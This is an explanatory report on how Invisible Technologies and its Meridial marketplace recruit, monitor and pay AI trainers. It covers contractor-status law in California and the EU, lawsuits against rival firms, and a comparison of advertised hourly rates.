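# Invisible Technologies' AI trainers: recruitment, pay and working conditions

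## Who are Invisible's AI trainers, and how are they recruited?

Invisible Technologies is a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with AI trainers, who write, rate, rank or correct the material used to train and test AI models. Francis Pedraza founded the company in 2015, by its own account. *Invisible at $134M in revenue*, a profile by the analyst Jan-Erik Asplund for the research firm Sacra, says it began as a virtual assistant service. One of its jobs was digitizing menus for the food delivery company DoorDash, according to *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers*, a Reuters report of September 2024. Pedraza told Reuters that OpenAI approached Invisible in the spring of 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, because an early version of the chatbot gave false answers and OpenAI wanted people to help correct it. Other developers followed. Invisible names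 Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS as clients. Cohere and AI21 confirmed to Reuters that they were clients, but Microsoft did not. Invisible reports revenue of $134 million for 2024.

Since about 2026, Invisible has recruited its trainers as independent contractors through Meridial, a marketplace it runs. On Meridial's home page, *Work at the frontier. On your terms*, the company claims ten years of "powering frontier AI training." The company is roughly that old, but its work for AI developers started in 2022, if Pedraza's account is right.

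Independent reporting on the trainers is scarce. Apart from Reuters, the main press account is Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023). Much of the other available information comes from the company's web pages and job ads, or from anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, where workers and applicants rate employers.

### What the trainers do

Much of the work is used in two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or correct example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank the model's own answers. The developer then usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs people who can write a good answer, while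 RLHF, at least in principle, only requires them to recognize one.

In 2023 a contractor on Invisible's OpenAI work showed Business Insider how a task went. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement and stayed anonymous, but the outlet verified his identity and employment. Trainers began a shift by opening an internal work browser and checking their team's task list. A task might be to hold a conversation with the model on a random topic, with its web browsing switched off. The trainer typed a prompt and the model generated four responses. For each response, the trainer used a drop-down menu to mark the kinds of error in it, such as factual mistakes, faulty grammar or harassment. The trainer then scored the severity of the errors from one to seven, with seven meaning "basically perfect," wrote what an ideal response would have been, and submitted the task. The result went to OpenAI and to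 quality checkers at Invisible.

A task of this kind produces scores suited to RLHF and a written answer suited to supervised fine-tuning. Business Insider did not report how OpenAI used either. The contractor also described more basic duties, such as reading conversations between the AI and its users to flag messages that might be illegal, private, offensive or full of errors. Other trainers worked on the model's coding or creative writing, or taught it to stop saying certain things. These details come from one contractor and cover work for only one client.

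A source familiar with OpenAI's processes told Reuters that the company's researchers think up experiments, for example to reduce false answers or improve writing style, and carry them out with trainers from Invisible and other suppliers. Dozens of experiments run at once, some on OpenAI's own tools and some on the suppliers'. Invisible finds people with degrees that fit the project, so the developer does not have to manage hundreds of trainers. Pedraza gave Swedish history and chemistry as examples of subjects on which OpenAI's computer scientists would need help.

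The list of duties has grown since then. Meridial's *Frequently asked questions about AI training projects* still lists RLHF and supervised fine-tuning first, along with red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behavior). It then adds work on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) attempts a job and receives a score for the result. According to Invisible Technologies' *Research-grade annotation, training, and evaluation for frontier models*, the environments it offers clients imitate business workflows, with data, software tools and company policies.

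Meridial lists five tasks here without defining them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. Environment design is building the simulated job. In "trajectory validation," a trainer reads the record of an agent's steps and checks that they were sound. "Judge model calibration" means comparing an automated grader's grades with those a person would give, and correcting the grader where they differ. The other two tasks are designing the reward signal, which is the rule that turns an outcome into a score, and looking for unusual cases in which that rule or the environment fails. Mathematicians do a variant of this work, and the duties in Meridial's job ad *Pure Mathematics Specialist* include constructing proofs, looking for subtle logical errors in them, and translating them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

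This work is quite different from scoring four chatbot replies, and clearly more demanding. Invisible does not publish how trainers' hours are split between the older kind of work and the newer.

### How many trainers there are

Published figures for the workforce range from "hundreds" to 22 million, mainly because they count different things. The lowest comes from internal Slack messages that Business Insider obtained in 2023, and it covers only the trainers on OpenAI's work. The same article cites a figure of close to 1,000 from the news site Semafor, which counted all the data-labeling contractors OpenAI had hired by January 2023, in places such as Eastern Europe and Latin America, rather than Invisible's workforce.

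In September 2024, Pedraza told Reuters that Invisible had 5,000 people in over 100 countries, and that more than 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI alone. Asplund, whose revenue figures run to the end of 2024, gives a workforce of more than 3,000 in at least 35 countries. If anything, his figure should be higher than Pedraza's, because it includes back-office workers as well as people who train models. Pedraza may have counted everyone signed up and Asplund only those working in a given period, but neither defined his figure. By about May 2025, Invisible Technologies' *Smarter, faster AI training* was offering clients "6000+ vetted experts." "Vetted" suggests that the figure counts everyone who had passed the entry tests, whether or not they had work that month.

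Meridial gives no headcount. Its home page lists more than 120 countries, more than 110 languages and more than 700 projects. The first two figures measure the workforce's spread rather than its size, since one person in each country would be enough to make the country claim true. It is also unclear whether the 700 projects are current or cumulative. The home page puts the figure next to the ten years in business, which suggests a total to date, but Meridial's FAQ presents it as the number of engagements open now.

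The 22 million figure comes from Invisible Technologies' *Human experts*, a page for clients, where it is labeled "Access to global experts." It is 4,400 times Pedraza's figure and cannot be a count of people at work. It is most likely the number of people the company could look up and contact through a database, though the page doesn't explain it. At the other extreme, the job board Remote Rocketship, which carries ads from Invisible Technologies, lists the company's size as 201 to 500 employees. That range can only refer to salaried staff, because the trainers are contractors.

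Several thousand trainers is a fair estimate for 2024 and 2025, but there is no usable figure for 2026. The range of languages seems to have widened. Invisible advertised more than 30 in May 2025 and now advertises more than 110. It has been recruiting for small languages, as in Meridial's *Irish Gaelic Language Specialist* (2026), an ad from June 2026. By August it was also looking for specialists in the English of Ireland, in Meridial's *English (Ireland) Language Specialist* (2026).

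### The steps of recruitment

Meridial's *What to expect* divides the process into seven steps. An applicant first chooses a project that suits their skills and languages. They then fill in a profile with their background and available hours, and confirm an email address. Some projects require a check of expertise in a field such as law, coding or linguistics. Meridial then verifies the applicant's identity, the only step that requires a camera. Those who pass are invited to join the marketplace, not the project they chose at the start. They then wait for a project that matches their profile. When one comes up, Meridial sends a second invitation, which they can accept or decline, and shares the scope and details with those who accept. Before starting, they sign a statement of work, which sets the scope, rate and expected length of that project.

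Meridial also requires proficiency in English, even from people who will work in another language, and a computer with 8GB of memory and a stable connection. Students and recent graduates have a shorter application process. According to Meridial's *Build the future of AI between classes*, they express interest, take an aptitude check and a "workflow evaluation," and have their profile activated, and those who qualify can often begin reviewing project invitations within 48 hours.

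It is unclear how selective Invisible is. Asplund says it accepts about 6% of applicants, but he does not specify whether that means entry to the pool or a place on a project, and his figure predates Meridial. Some contractors have also had to qualify for certification after joining. When Invisible cut 31 contractors in March 2023, a manager told staff that some of them were still in onboarding and had not met the standard for certification, according to a recording that Business Insider obtained.

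Invisible Technologies (2026) has since announced, on March 10, that it had agreed to acquire WeCP, a firm founded in India that sells technical assessments. WeCP has built more than 18,000 assessment frameworks for specific roles and fields, in areas such as engineering, banking and health care, and Invisible intends to integrate them into Meridial. The purchase was not yet complete, and the announcement gave no date for when applicants would start taking the new tests. If the plan goes ahead, Meridial could test an oncologist on oncology as well as on English and logic. It would also push recruitment further toward automated testing. WeCP's chief executive, Abhishek Kaushik, explained the deal by saying that traditional vetting "does not scale" for this kind of work.

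### How expert the experts are

Invisible presents its trainers to clients as highly qualified experts. Its *Human experts* page advertises doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs who have spent decades in practice, and the company asks prospective customers whether they need "a PhD in quantum physics." Pedraza described the trainers to Reuters in similar terms, but included "knowledge work specialists" alongside people with master's degrees and doctorates. The only figure Invisible has given, on the client page from May 2025, is that "over 30%" of its experts had credentials at master's or PhD level. That would be about 1,800 of 6,000 people, leaving up to 70% without an advanced degree. The figure combines the two degrees, so the number of PhDs could be much smaller.

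Some job ads are for the kind of people described in the sales pitch. In a job-board copy of its *Domain Advisor Consultant* ad, Meridial seeks "the top 1%" of various fields and expressly rules out generalists. Another ad, *Math Expert (SME)*, is for a highly experienced pure mathematician to set technical standards and review other people's work.

For lower-level roles, the requirements vary even when the work is the same. An ad for a Swahili specialist, which Meridial also carries on its own job board as *Swahili Language Specialist*, describes a master's or PhD in the language or a related field as "ideal." Invisible Technologies' ad for the equivalent Russian post requires no degree and describes real-world experience as essential. Yet both ads list identical duties: converse with the model, verify its facts and logic, record errors so that others can reproduce them, and suggest improvements.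 The difference may depend on how many qualified speakers of each language Invisible expected to find, or on who wrote the ad. In both cases, a degree looks more like a preference than something the work requires.

On its *Human experts* page, Invisible Technologies advertises licensed physicians, nurses and clinical specialists "with years of clinical experience." But in December 2025, its listing for an *Arabic Speaking Medical Specialist* on a university job board was open to nursing and medical students, including undergraduates. The job was to test a model on topics including differential diagnosis, drug interactions and treatment protocols, and to check its answers for accuracy. A good medical student can catch many errors in such answers, but a client who had read the sales page would probably expect someone more experienced.

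Some posts require no expertise. Meridial's *AI Training Generalist (No Prior Experience Needed)* ad seeks entry-level workers in the United States, who may be early in their studies or still deciding what to specialize in. Trainers review model outputs and follow guidelines, with examples to help them. The student program is for rating search results. Meridial also promises that "No AI experience" is necessary, but that is weaker evidence that a post is open to non-experts, since experts in other fields, such as surgeons, may have no background in AI either.

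These posts are compatible with Meridial's talk of experts because it defines the word broadly. On the student page, an "expert" is an independent contractor who contributes specialized skills to projects on the platform, which covers anyone Meridial engages. On the same page, Meridial attributes eight testimonials to students and recent graduates, including one from an American mother who likes being able to get her son off to school. On the home page, it attributes the same eight, with the same names and countries, to its experts.

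None of this shows that Invisible made up its highly qualified trainers. Cohere and Invisible have both described PhD-level work, and there is demand for it. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told Reuters in 2024 that his company had gone within a year from hiring undergraduates to hiring licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. He was talking about Cohere's internal trainers, although Cohere also uses Invisible's. But job ads show only whom a company was looking for, and the best available figure for the people Invisible took on is the company's own "over 30%".

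### What applicants report

Fifteen applicants for four of Invisible's trainer job titles described the process in Glassdoor reviews between June 2024 and March 2026. Eight had accepted an offer. Six rated the experience positive, six neutral and three negative. The reviews are anonymous, the sample is small and self-selected, and nearly all the reviews date from before Meridial or from the changeover.

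The reviews mostly describe tests. In Glassdoor's *Advanced AI Trainer Interview* (2025), an applicant from Dublin recalled three stages "in lieu of interview" in June 2024: an English test, an exercise in judging AI-generated text and writing prompts and responses, and some video questions. Another applicant, that September, spent about 20 minutes on a language test and 10 on a reading test. In Glassdoor's *Advanced AI Data Trainer Interview* (2025), an applicant in Barcelona described taking an English test in 2023 and then having a few days to complete a practical case on data annotation.

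By 2025 the tests seem to have become longer. In Glassdoor's *AI Trainer Interview* (2025), an applicant in Buenos Aires reported three one-hour assessments, in English, reasoning and Spanish, and was annoyed at giving up three hours without speaking to a human. Another applicant reviewed on the same page had 50 seconds for a question. In Glassdoor's *Advanced AI Data Trainer Interview* (2024), a successful applicant from Newcastle described an English test, a fine-tuning exercise and three further assessments for a specific project, over ten months in all. A programmer in Bengaluru waited about three months and thought the tests were nothing like the job. Other applicants got through the process in a week or two.

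Four of the fifteen said they didn't deal with a person at any stage. A trainer hired in Los Angeles in 2023 had already called the process automated, and liked it. But a recruit from Alicante who went through it in September 2025 said applicants are sometimes interviewed by a member of staff or an AI. Applicants disagreed about the tests. In Glassdoor's *Remote AI Trainer Interview* (2025), an applicant in Tijuana praised the examination in both English and the target language as thorough. An applicant in Bratislava wrote on the same page that they had passed a difficult hour-long language test but then declined to go further, asking why it took so much time for low pay and no certainty of a job.

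The most serious complaint came from someone who applied for a particular training position in June 2025. The applicant spent a couple of hours over several days on language and logic tests unrelated to that position, then received an email saying they had been "accepted into the system" and would hear if a suitable project appeared. Nobody had asked about their availability. The applicant called it a "bait-and-switch" and accused the company of "stockpiling" people for work that might never come.

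Meridial's description of its process supports much of this. The seven steps begin with a project, and anyone without a match ends up in a pool. The company is open about this on its website. It warns on the home page that access to the network "does not guarantee project engagements," and it tells applicants that their profile will stay active if nothing suits them at present. Keeping a pool also makes sense for Invisible, which promises clients experts at short notice. The applicant's narrower objection was that the job listings should say that applicants may end up in a pool. The generalist ad contains a long notice about visas but no warning that a person can apply, pass every test and still get no work.

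## What does contractor status mean for the trainers?

A trainer assigned to a project from the pool is self-employed. Meridial states in its FAQ that trainers are not employees of Meridial or Invisible. They can choose when they work, but they lack most of the legal protections employees have. In California, where Invisible has its headquarters, employers owe their employees a minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. Independent contractors have none of these protections, according to *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which sues AI training companies on behalf of workers.

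### The stated terms

Meridial promises on its home page that trainers will see a project's rate and expected length before they commit, but the rate in a job ad is not always final. In its November 2026 ad *AI Generalist (No Experience Required) (US Only)*, Meridial offers $20 an hour but adds that it sets the exact fee after verifying the trainer's experience, expertise and location. The rate that applies is therefore the one in the statement of work. Meridial doesn't mention negotiation in the ad, but a trainer can turn down the offer.

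Meridial says on its *College students & recent grads* page that there are no minimum or maximum hours, and on its home page that everyone can work when it suits them. It pays every two weeks, directly to the trainer's account. It doesn't publish a notice period or any commitment to pay for the rest of a project that a client ends early.

Trainers supply their own secure computer and high-speed internet connection, and get no health insurance or paid leave. They are also responsible for their own taxes, according to Meridial's page *The expert network built for frontier AI training*. In the United States, that includes self-employment tax.

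Meridial will not sponsor or support a visa. Trainers who accept a statement of work confirm that they already have the right to do the work where they live. The notice in Meridial's ads for American generalists names the F-1 student visa and the H-1B visa for skilled workers. This could matter to quite a few applicants, since the ads are aimed partly at students.

### Monitoring during tasks

Trainers choose their hours, but Invisible can monitor them closely while they work. Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since March 2, allows the company to record a trainer's full screen during a task, including any other visible application. Its software also logs the applications in use, mouse and keyboard activity levels, and session length, partly to check the trainer's billed hours. The company may use the webcam to verify the trainer's identity and presence, collecting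 data on their face shape and eye movements. Some tasks require the webcam. Monitoring is a condition of access to the platform, so a trainer who objects may be unable to work through Meridial.

On its home page, however, Meridial tells applicants that they need a camera "for identity confirmation only, not during engagements." That can't be true of tasks that require the webcam. The home page may describe the typical project, but the policy is the more formal document, so trainers should probably go by it.

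The policy is also inconsistent about who can see the screen recordings. One passage limits access to Invisible's quality and compliance staff, but in another Invisible reserves the right to share recordings and webcam data with a client whose agreement requires it. Clients can also require their own monitoring tools, such as a time-tracker, and Invisible then treats the client as solely responsible for the data those tools collect.

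Trainers have some safeguards, including an indicator that shows when screen recording is on. Invisible deletes screen recordings and webcam data after 14 days unless it needs them for an investigation. It can also keep recordings longer if it needs them for a dispute. It keeps identity records and activity logs for up to three years, and may keep data about banned accounts indefinitely. It promises that a human will review any decision to terminate an account or flag it for fraud. This promise is the closest thing to a termination clause in Meridial's public documents.

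### The terms that are not public

The privacy policy refers to separate Terms of Use, but neither those terms nor any signed statements of work appear to be public. Little is therefore known about what trainers agree to on termination, confidentiality, ownership of their work and disputes.

Meridial's trainers very likely sign confidentiality agreements, though the evidence is indirect. The contractor who showed Business Insider his work in 2023 had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Invisible Technologies' *Terms of Service*, a contract for clients that was online in April 2024, allows Invisible to share a client's confidential information only with people who need it and have signed written agreements at least as strict. Trainers probably also sign over the rights to what they write, because an AI developer is unlikely to pay for training data it cannot freely use, but no public document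 confirms this.

The client contract also requires disputes to go to private arbitration and rules out class actions. These clauses bind clients and are not evidence of what trainers sign. If the trainers' contracts contain similar clauses, trainers with the same grievance could find it hard to sue together.

### California's ABC test

A contract that calls someone an independent contractor does not settle the matter in law. California presumes that a worker is an employee and puts the burden of proof on the company. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, sets out the three things a company has to prove under what lawyers call the ABC test:

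- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independently established trade or business of the same nature as the work.

If the company fails any one of the test's conditions, the worker is an employee and the company has misclassified them as a contractor. The test replaced an older, looser one for most working relationships but not all, so it may not cover every kind of expert Invisible engages.

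On part A, Invisible can point to the trainers' freedom to choose their hours and refuse projects, which few employees have. But part A also covers how people do the work, and Invisible has considerable say over that. Trainers follow task guidelines. In 2023 their submissions went to Invisible's quality checkers, and the company used performance measures in that year's cuts. The monitoring also counts against Invisible, since King & Siegel lists screen monitoring and compulsory tools among the signs of misclassification. Invisible could reply that anyone who buys services by the hour is entitled to check the hours and the quality, and that its clients demand some of these controls.

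Compulsory meetings at fixed times would also undercut the claim that trainers control their schedules. In a November 2025 Glassdoor review, *Flexible But Unrealistic Expectations*, a trainer wrote that "you make your own hours" but that the company had "started adding more and more meetings," often at inconvenient times because the workers lived in different countries. The reviewer didn't say whether the meetings were compulsory, and still gave the company four stars out of five. This is one anonymous review, and it predates the current privacy policy.

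Part B looks hardest for Invisible. Its best argument is that Meridial merely "connects independent contractors with AI training projects," so its business would be matchmaking, not AI training. But Meridial takes credit on its home page for a decade of AI training, and it says in its FAQ that it gets projects directly from AI labs "rather than operating as an open marketplace." It also sets the rates and pays the trainers. Invisible has other lines of business, including back-office work, but a company can have more than one usual business. A developer that hires Invisible for AI training is paying for the work that trainers do.

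Whether part C is met depends on the trainer. A freelance translator who rates translations for several AI companies might well meet it. A surgeon with a private practice runs a business, but treating patients is not obviously work "of the same nature" as grading a chatbot's medical answers. A student who joined through an ad that asked for no experience is unlikely to have an independent business in AI training.

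Based on the public facts, Invisible would probably struggle to prove part B for any trainer in California, and part C for many of the less experienced ones. A court would have much more evidence, including on whether meetings are compulsory, whether trainers who decline projects get fewer invitations afterwards, and whether trainers may work for Invisible's competitors or directly for its clients. The 2024 client contract barred clients from recruiting Invisible's "employees" for a year after the contract ended, but did not specify whether that included contractors.

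Most trainers would probably have no claim under this test, whatever the evidence showed, because they live outside California. Clarkson Law Firm suggests that people elsewhere may have claims if the company is headquartered in the state, as Invisible is. But Clarkson is looking for clients, and the one large settlement so far covers only people who lived in California.

### The cases against Scale AI and Surge AI

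That settlement involves Scale AI, a San Francisco company that recruits AI trainers through a platform called Outlier. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several Scale executives in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale attracted workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce their pay. He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when a task overran the company's time estimate, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. He argued that the workers were employees because Scale controlled their work in these ways and labeling data was its core business.

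Two more suits followed within weeks. In one, Outlier workers said Scale had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

Scale denied liability but agreed, after mediation, to pay $12.5 million to settle the wage claims. The fund covers people who worked for Scale, for Smart Ecosystem or through HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel reports that the court has given preliminary approval. The firm sees the settlement as a sign of how hard it is for companies like Scale to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. The settlement did not resolve whether the workers were employees.

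Clarkson, which brought the Scale case, filed a similar one against Surge AI on May 20, 2025. Surge's annotators train models for clients including Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The complaint accuses Surge of deliberately misclassifying them and gaining a "major windfall in labor costs" at their expense. The alleged violations include failing to pay the minimum wage and overtime, and denying meal and rest breaks. Clarkson adds that Surge did not pay for training time or reimburse expenses. The case's current status is unclear. Clarkson's page on its AI cases gives no outcome, but it also omits the Scale settlement, so it may be out of date.

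Web searches found no lawsuit against Invisible over its trainers' contractor status, but they did not cover court dockets or regulators' records, so they cannot rule one out. The allegations against Scale and Surge are not evidence of how Invisible treats its trainers.

### Trainers in the European Union

For trainers in the European Union, the main new law is the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. Under the directive, a company is a "digital labour platform" if it provides a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organizes paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. The work can take place online, and the company can be based outside the EU as long as people do the work inside it.

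Invisible's business seems to fit. AI developers order the work, Meridial organizes people to do it remotely for pay, and under its privacy policy Invisible Technologies may analyze monitoring data automatically to detect fraud or breaches of its terms. Organizing the people who produce the data is a large part of what Invisible offers, even if it might argue that it sells data rather than labor.

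Even if Meridial counted as a platform, the directive would presume that its trainers were employees only where the facts pointed to control and direction. The company could try to rebut that presumption. Each country defines control and direction under its own law and practice, with regard to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, so a trainer in Spain and one in Romania could have different statuses under the same statement of work.

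Some of the directive's protections also apply to the self-employed, including the requirement that a human make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Invisible's promise that such decisions are "subject to human review" may fall short of this if the reviewer only checks a decision made by software.

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four countries under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, over Scale AI's monitoring of AI trainers. The complaints, announced in noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, challenge how much information Scale's Outlier platform collects about its workers and whether it has lawful grounds to do so. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it disclosed its practices and that workers agreed to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being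 surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). By early November, no regulator had established any wrongdoing.

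## How much does the work pay?

Recent ads for Invisible's trainers offer $6 to $100 an hour. In the United States, people without specialist skills can mostly expect about $15 to $20, and lawyers $50 or more. Nearly all the available figures are advertised rates. The only evidence of what trainers actually receive is one analyst's estimate and a handful of anonymous reviews.

### Advertised rates

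In September 2024, Reuters reported that Invisible paid up to $40 an hour, depending on the trainer's location and the complexity of the work. Later rates come from Meridial's pages and from copies of its ads on job boards. The largest collection is on the job board of Remote, a payroll and hiring company. One undated version lists 51 posts at Invisible, 47 of them with a range that starts at $6 or $8 and ends at $65. The only post without a rate is for "the top 1%" of various fields.

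Pay ranges are higher for lawyers and some senior experts. Meridial's *Litigation Specialist* ad (June 2026) requires a law degree and an active license. Invisible Agency's *Freelance AI Trainer* ad (May 2026), which has the same pay terms as Invisible's other ads, is for people who run American restaurants, hotels, shops or service businesses and can test AI features designed for merchants. Rat Race Rebellion, a site for people who want to work from home, carried two ads for less specialized work in June 2026, *Tech Start-Up is Hiring!* and *Part-Time*.

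| Work | Hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training in general | Up to $40 | September 2024 | Reuters |
| Rating search results (students and recent graduates) | $15 to $20 | Undated | Meridial |
| Evaluating search engines | Up to $20 | June 2026 | Rat Race Rebellion |
| Generalists in the US, no experience needed | $20 | Undated; same rate in November 2026 | Meridial |
| Annotating social media, no degree needed | $16 to $28 | June 2026 | Rat Race Rebellion |
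| Most language and subject specialists | $6 or $8 to $65 | December 2025 | Remote |
| Software engineers | $25 to $50 | December 2025 | Remote |
| Legal specialists in the UK | $50 to $75 | December 2025 | Remote |
| Litigators in the US | $50 to $75 | June 2026 | Meridial |
| Audio engineering experts | $25 to $100 | December 2025 | Remote |
| Business owners in the US | $25 to $100 | May 2026 | Invisible Agency |

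The latest dated specialist rate is from July 2026, when the job site ResumeGeni carried an Invisible ad for a *Human Pathogens and Clinic Specialist*, a role for experts in infectious disease, at the usual $8 to $65.

Job ads make it hard to tell whether pay has gone up or down, because they are for different work. Invisible Technologies' *AI Data Trainer*, an old, undated ad, offered college students $5 an hour, a third of the lowest rate Meridial now advertises to students. But that job was a summer internship in labeling data and writing answers, while the current student work is rating search results.

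### What a wide range means

An applicant can learn very little about their likely pay from a range of $6 to $65. On Remote, posts for chief executives, secretaries, neuroscientists, Photoshop specialists and Swahili speakers all offer $8 to $65. Meridial's *Marathi Language Specialist* (2026) ad, for India, offers $6 to $65 and describes a master's or PhD as ideal. Its *Medical Specialist (Fluent in Arabic)* ad offers the same range. This looks like a standard range meant to cover every country and level of experience, rather than one set for each job.

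The exact rate depends on experience, expertise and location, but Meridial doesn't publish how much each affects pay. Two people could therefore be paid very different rates for the same task because one lives in a cheaper country. According to most of the ads, final offers "may vary from the pay range listed," so an offer could fall outside the range.

According to Meridial's *Help center*, the company publishes a pay range for each project so that experts can assess the project before they commit. A range this wide doesn't help them much, and they get the exact rate only with the statement of work.

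### Annual salaries on job boards

Some job boards turn these hourly rates into annual salaries. RemoteJobs.org lists Invisible Technologies' *English Language Data Contributor (Multimodal)* as a full-time job paying $12,480 to $135,200 a year, which is $6 to $65 an hour for 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year. But the ad itself describes contract work at those hourly rates and gives no number of hours. Someone working 10 hours a week at the top rate would earn $33,800 a year, a quarter of the listed maximum.

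The top rate is unlikely anyway, because the post is entry-level, with a preference for recent graduates and people early in their careers. The bottom rate is odd too, because the job is open only to people in the United States, where $6 an hour is below the federal minimum wage for employees. Invisible may have pasted its worldwide range into an American ad. In February 2026, the job site PitchMeAI carried an ad with almost the same wording and a flat rate of $19, which is probably a better guide to what a beginner would get. PitchMeAI also converted its rate into an annual salary, $39,520.

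Besides rating answers, trainers in the English-language post supply audio, video and images, including recordings of their own voice and likeness, for use in developing AI systems. The hourly rate therefore pays for their personal data as well as their time.

### Take-home pay at $20 an hour

An American trainer on the generalist rate owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. The tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of net earnings, or about 14.1% of each dollar earned, which leaves $17.17 of every $20. An employee on the same wage would keep $18.47 after the equivalent taxes, because the employer pays half.

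The table shows average monthly income, rounded to the nearest dollar, for a trainer with no business expenses.

| Hours a week | Earnings | Self-employment tax | Left after that tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $3,467 | $490 | $2,977 |
| 10 | $867 | $122 | $744 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The trainer would pay federal and state income tax and health insurance out of what is left. The trainer would also pay business expenses, such as a share of the internet bill, but these would reduce taxable earnings.

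A trainer who had one month of each kind would average about $1,240 a month. Hours can matter more than the rate. Working 10 hours a week at $65 an hour brings in $2,817 a month before tax, less than working 40 hours a week at $20 an hour.

### "No platform cut"

Meridial promises trainers "No platform cut" on its home page. This presumably means that a trainer whose statement of work sets a rate of $20 an hour receives the full $20, without the commission that some freelance marketplaces deduct. The promise would hold even if Invisible charged the client much more than $20.

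Asplund estimates in *Invisible vs Mercor* that Invisible charged AI labs $30 to $45 an hour for rating and annotation and paid the raters $15 to $20. If the lowest pay went with the lowest price and the highest pay with the highest price, raters received between 44% and 50% of what the client paid. Meridial doesn't promise to show trainers the client's price, so they can't easily check their share.

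Invisible uses part of the rest to find and test trainers, manage projects, check the work and run its software. In his other profile of the company, Asplund puts its 2024 profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization at 11% of revenue. That figure covers all of Invisible's business, including the back-office work.

Asplund's estimate of the hourly margin is also rough. It predates Meridial, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. The other profile gives a different price range, $10 to $40 an hour, but describes it as historical and includes basic administrative work in it. Asplund's estimate can't apply to everyone, because lawyers on $50 to $75 an hour earn more than the highest price in it. Invisible must charge more than that for them or lose money on their work.

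### Which hours are paid

Meridial also promises that "All time on projects is paid," but which hours this covers depends on when a project starts. The tests for joining the marketplace come before any statement of work, so they are very likely unpaid.

The assessments seem to be unpaid, though there is no direct confirmation of this. Meridial doesn't mention payment in its description of the steps before a project, or on its student page. A trainer who complained about the "many assessments" in Glassdoor's *Hit or miss* (2024) didn't mention pay for them, and neither did Bryant, a blogger on remote work who reported in June 2026 that they can take several hours. But the applicant in Buenos Aires would have had less reason to resent giving up three hours to tests if Invisible had paid for them, and a company that paid people to apply would probably advertise it.

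Meridial doesn't say whether reading the guidelines and practicing the task during onboarding count as time on the project. They reasonably could, once a trainer has signed a statement of work.

Unpaid preparation lowers real hourly pay most on short projects. At $20 an hour, five unpaid hours before a 20-hour project reduce the real rate to $16, but before a 200-hour project they reduce it only to about $19.50.

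Workers at Scale AI's Outlier platform have reported much larger losses. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one worker in Portugal put their real hourly pay at about $4 after counting all unpaid work, one in the United States at under $5, and one in Germany at $7. Some of Outlier's British ads also warned of lower rates during onboarding. The hourly figures are individual workers' estimates, and there is no comparable evidence about Invisible.

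Invisible seems to pay trainers as promised for the hours they work and log. In the Glassdoor review *Mixed Feelings* (2024), a trainer who gave the company two stars out of five still wrote that it always paid on time and in full for the hours worked. In another Glassdoor review, *Unpredictable and unprofessional* (2024), a trainer described being "left waiting for weeks without pay" for a project to resume. A trainer in that position might feel that they were still on the project, but Invisible evidently did not count the wait as paid time.

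### How the rates compare with other firms'

Pay comparisons are only useful when the work and the country match, and few ads match on both. One of the closest pairs is for rating search results. TELUS Digital, which also supplies AI developers with annotators, offered Americans $14 an hour in UNC Charlotte's *Content Reviewer*, an ad that closed in October 2026. Meridial's $15 to $20 for students is slightly higher, but it doesn't specify a country.

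Invisible appears to pay generalists less than at least one rival. DataAnnotation's *Train AI. Get Paid* advertises $25 to $30 or more an hour, against Meridial's $20 in the United States. DataAnnotation also offers "domain experts," including lawyers, $50 to $100 or more. Invisible's range for lawyers also starts at $50 but doesn't go as high. DataAnnotation doesn't say which countries its rates apply to.

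The largest gap is in medicine. An Invisible ad for doctors, copied in ResumeGeni's *Medic/Doctor*, offers $8 to $65 an hour. Mercor's *Tele-Health Professionals* offers health professionals $60 to $180, so Invisible's top rate is barely above Mercor's lowest. Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers radiologists in the United States up to $120, though radiologists are among the better-paid doctors. Location may also explain part of the gap, since Invisible's range has to cover doctors in countries where medical pay is low. Still, an American physician would have good reason to try other companies first.

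Pay rates for finance trainers are closer. Invisible Technologies' *Advanced AI Data Trainer (Finance)*, an expired and undated ad, offered a starting rate of $18 to $22.50 anywhere in the world. It required an advanced degree and extensive experience, yet described the role as "entry-level." Cohere, one of Invisible's clients, has offered its own finance trainers in Canada $30 an hour, presumably in Canadian dollars (a little over US$20). It offered the same rate for general language work. Invisible's offer might have been attractive to a qualified analyst in a lower-wage country.

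TELUS Digital has advertised annotation work open to people worldwide at $6 to $18 an hour, depending partly on location. That range has the same minimum as Invisible's but a far lower maximum.

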